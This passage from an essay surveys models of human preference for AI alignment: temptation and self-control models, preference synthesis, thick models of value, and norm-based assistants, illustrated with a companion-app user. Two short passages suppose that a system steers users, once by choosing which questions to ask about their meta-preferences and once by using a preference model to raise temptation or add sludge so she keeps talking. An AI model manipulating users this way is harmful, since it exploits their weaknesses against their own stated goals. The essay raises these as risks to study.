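*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) starts from the popularity of Christmas clubs, savings accounts that for many years paid no interest. People used these accounts because they made the money harder to spend. The paper models a person as one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period, while the planner cares about all of them. The budget is limited, so whatever one doer spends leaves less for the others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described the model among Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

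Shefrin and Thaler distinguish conflict at a single moment from preferences that change over time. Suppose a man always prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner. Knowing this doesn't tell him which to buy at three, unless he also thinks one of the preferences is right. Another man orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. He recognises this as a mistake, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order at three. The two men's changing choices alone wouldn't show which of them wants help, so an accurate model would also have to include what each man thinks of his own preferences.

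Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, represent the conflict without dividing the person in two. They ask how she ranks menus, the sets of options she will later choose from. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can be any options on the menu. The commitment ranking u is how she ranks options when she can rule out temptation in advance, and v is how tempting each option is. The formula assumes that she later picks whatever makes u + v largest. If she resists the most tempting option, the effort costs her the difference in v.

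For the woman, suppose u is 6 for sleeping and 2 for talking, and sleeping has no temptation value.

| Options at eleven | Temptation to talk | What she does | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep only, because she locked the app | – | Sleeps | 6 |
| Sleep or talk | 3 | Sleeps, with an effort | 3 |
| Sleep or talk | 5 | Talks | 2 |
| Talk only | 3 or 5 | Talks | 2 |

When the temptation is 3, the lock is worth 3 points to her even though she would have slept without it. A system that recorded only whether she slept would have no reason to offer one. Her willingness to pay for a lock could reveal the effort of resisting, which makes this model easier to test than most accounts of inner conflict.

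However, the model assumes that options no longer on the menu don't tempt her, but she might lie awake wishing she hadn't locked the app. It also assumes that only the most tempting option matters, so a phone with both a companion and a video feed is no harder to resist than a phone with only the more tempting of the two. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations could add up instead. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that their central assumption excludes other plausible kinds of temptation.

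More importantly for an AI companion, the model keeps her preferences fixed across its two periods, so it can't represent an app that raises the temptation from 3 to 5. It also includes no check on u, which might reflect shame about needing company. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall, 2013) extends the model to someone who expects temptation but is also unsure what is best. Such a person has a reason to keep some options open, so her uncertainty could explain why she doesn't lock the app for a whole year.

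### Combining everything into one utility function

Another approach, from Stuart Armstrong, is to collect a person's partial preferences, weight them, and combine them into a single utility function. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the method for an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins.

The robot's answers vary when people ask it the same question in different ways, so each partial preference has an average weight and a measure of how much that weight varies. Meta-preferences change these weights. One meta-preference, that only preferences involving the bins should count, is strong enough to eliminate the robot's preferences about objects on the conveyor belt. Another, that eggs and cubes should be treated alike, is weaker and brings their weights closer without making them equal. The robot can also have a preference about the method, such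 as giving less weight to preferences whose weights vary a lot.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this might work for the woman. Comfort favours talking tonight with a weight of 5. Rest and tomorrow's work each favour sleeping with a weight of 2, so talking wins by 5 to 4. She also has a meta-preference that comfort should count for less, and its weight is subtracted from comfort's. If it is only a vague wish with a weight of 0.5, talking still wins, by 4.5 to 4. If its weight is 3, sleeping wins by 4 to 2. This fits Franklin and colleagues' caution about weak meta-preferences.

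An earlier post, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, used a cruder rule in which higher-order preferences always overrode lower-order ones. It also gave an example of why a system may need to consider preferences of a still higher order. Most people would agree that a choice between two desserts shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy, and would take a different slice if someone removed the largest. The guest has a good reason to break the principle and would probably endorse doing so.

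The post points out that a system could influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing what to ask them. It suggests learning from data the system can't affect, such as someone's behaviour over the previous year. That would prevent this kind of manipulation, but it could hold the person to what they wanted last year.

The toy model also shows a problem with requiring a single utility function. The robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one elsewhere, but the method has to assign numbers anyway, so it gives the two groups the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get positive scores, though the robot dislikes objects moving along it. The post calls these values odd. This may do little harm in a sorting robot, but applying the same rule to the woman would turn questions she has never settled into definite instructions.

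### Recording why someone wants something

Weights show how much each consideration counts but not why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this is a general problem with preference rankings. Someone may put her career before her relationships because she is ambitious or because her family pressures her, and the ranking would be the same. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by excluding some choices, such as those made under addiction, or by adding meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues object that these repairs depend on judgements from outside the ranking, such as what counts as full information.

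Proponents of "thick models of value" don't think a written list of values is enough either. If a developer instructs an AI model to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. Thick models restrict what can count as a value and show how values relate to each other. A thick model could accept only values of a certain kind, such as those that are part of living well. It could also require values to come from real situations or practices, test whether they serve some basic purpose, or require each new value to improve on an older one.

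The main example is a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. People who first wanted a reply that quoted the Bible against abortion went on to mention, for example, giving the girl a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

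This is a promising way to find common ground, but people can agree that a process is fair even if it didn't record their values accurately. As with the feed interviews, the questions may have shaped the answers. Edelman and colleagues point out that researchers can't ask for people's preferences in every possible comparison, so they need some idea of what values are before they can choose the questions.

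For the companion app, the method could record that the woman values being there for her friends, and why. This would help the app with situations she never mentioned, such as a friend phoning during one of her two evenings. But the method deliberately filters out wants that don't express values, so a complete model would have to record her craving somewhere else for the app to help her resist it. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

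### Would norms for assistants be enough?

All these proposals try to describe the user better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which shares some authors with *Full-Stack Alignment*, argues that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. For a general assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does.

On this view, preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people build them from reasons and values. In the paper's three-step model of a decision, a person evaluates her options in several ways, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then acts. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may be unable to do the second step. A good assistant would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which she prefers,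 let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others.

The paper also argues that RLHF already works partly this way. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they would like to receive, so the ratings are evidence about a standard even if developers call them preferences.

This approach does not require choosing one layer of the woman's preferences as the final authority. Depending on the norm, it may still require a layered model of her.

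| Norm for a companion app | What the app needs to know about her |
|---|---|
| Don't pretend to be hurt when she leaves | Nothing |
| Stop at the time she set | The time, and what to do if she asks for longer |
| Don't exploit her cravings | Which of her wants are cravings |
| Help her values develop without manipulating her | What she values, how that has changed, and which influences she accepts |

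Some valuable protections therefore need no model of her, and a company could adopt them now. The norm about stopping involves two layers, because at midnight she may ask the app to ignore the limit. The last two norms need most of the parts described earlier. *Beyond Preferences* accepts that assistants "still have to learn the preference of each user", but treats this as separate from learning how to assist. The separation is helpful as long as it doesn't suggest that learning each user's preferences has become easy.

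The role itself may be unclear, too. People have a fair idea of what a good assistant does, but a companion app could resemble a friend, an entertainer or a counsellor, and different norms apply to each. An entertainer may reasonably try to keep her attention for an evening, but a counsellor shouldn't try to make her dependent.

### What researchers can measure now

Researchers can already measure something relevant to each part, but mostly for groups, or for one person over a short time.

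| Part of the model | What researchers can do now | What is still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and conflicts | Ask what people actually and ideally want, or offer them a lock | Finding out what they would want after careful thought |
| Beliefs | Correct an error and see whether the preference changes | Knowing which beliefs matter |
| Change over time | Ask the same people at least three times | Waiting long enough to see lasting change |
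| History | Keep a record of what the system showed someone | Knowing what else influenced them |
| Preferences about change | Ask which kinds of influence people accept | Knowing whether they would say the same after the change |
| Effect of asking | Vary the wording and order at random | Measuring the effect on one person |
| No settled preference | Repeat questions and allow "no preference" as an answer | Distinguishing this from a misunderstanding |

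The baseline for influence has the same limitation. A company could give a new feature to a random half of its users and compare them with the rest. This would show how much the feature changed people on average, but not what any particular user would have wanted without it.

Even simple questions about what people value may not reveal what drives their ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, the ratings were at least as closely related to features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, as to the researchers' measures of the seven qualities.

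People may still have been right about their priorities. The researchers estimated the qualities from features of the text, which may have captured them poorly, and a longer answer may also be more useful. But the mismatch means a developer can't turn "I value honesty" directly into a rule for scoring answers. The model would need to store the stated priority and the pattern in the ratings separately, and leave open how they are related.

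### The risks of knowing someone this well

A model that could help the woman keep to two evenings a week would also help a company that wanted her to stay longer. In the temptation example, sleeping beats talking by 4 points on her commitment ranking, and the temptation to talk is 3 points. Anyone who knew those numbers could work out that raising the temptation by slightly more than 1 point would keep her up. A record of which arguments persuade her, and in what order, could be misused in the same way.

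Franklin and colleagues discuss "sludge", which includes making something slower or more complicated than it needs to be. If the model predicted that her resolve usually fades by Thursday, the company could make the lock take several days to set up, without having to make the conversation more tempting.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours detailed personalisation but recommends safeguards. Users should be able to see what a system has inferred about them, overrule it on particular points, and reset their profile. Companies should collect only the data they need. Where possible, they should also use techniques such as federated learning, which trains a shared model without gathering everyone's raw data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to make individuals harder to identify. The paper also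 suggests that systems learn meta-preferences, such as a wish not to get trapped in a filter bubble.

These are sensible safeguards, but some conflict with an accurate model. A system has to keep old data to record how a preference formed, and a strict privacy policy would delete that data. A reset button lets her clear a wrong model of her preferences, but at midnight she could also use it to erase the limit she set on Sunday. She could choose in advance to delay changes to the limit until the next morning, while keeping the right to delete her data or leave the service at once.

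Showing people their profiles could change what they believe about their own preferences. If the app tells the woman that she prefers quiet evenings at home, she may start to believe it, as some people did with false records of their answers in the choice blindness experiments. It would be safer to show her the evidence, such as how often she stayed in and what she said about it, and let her describe the preference herself.

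Some of the danger is avoidable because many systems need far less than the full model. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an app with little lasting effect on people could use a much simpler model. Even a companion can do some useful things with very little information. To keep the woman to two evenings a week, it needs a calendar, a count of the evenings she has used, and her instructions for what to do when she asks for a third.
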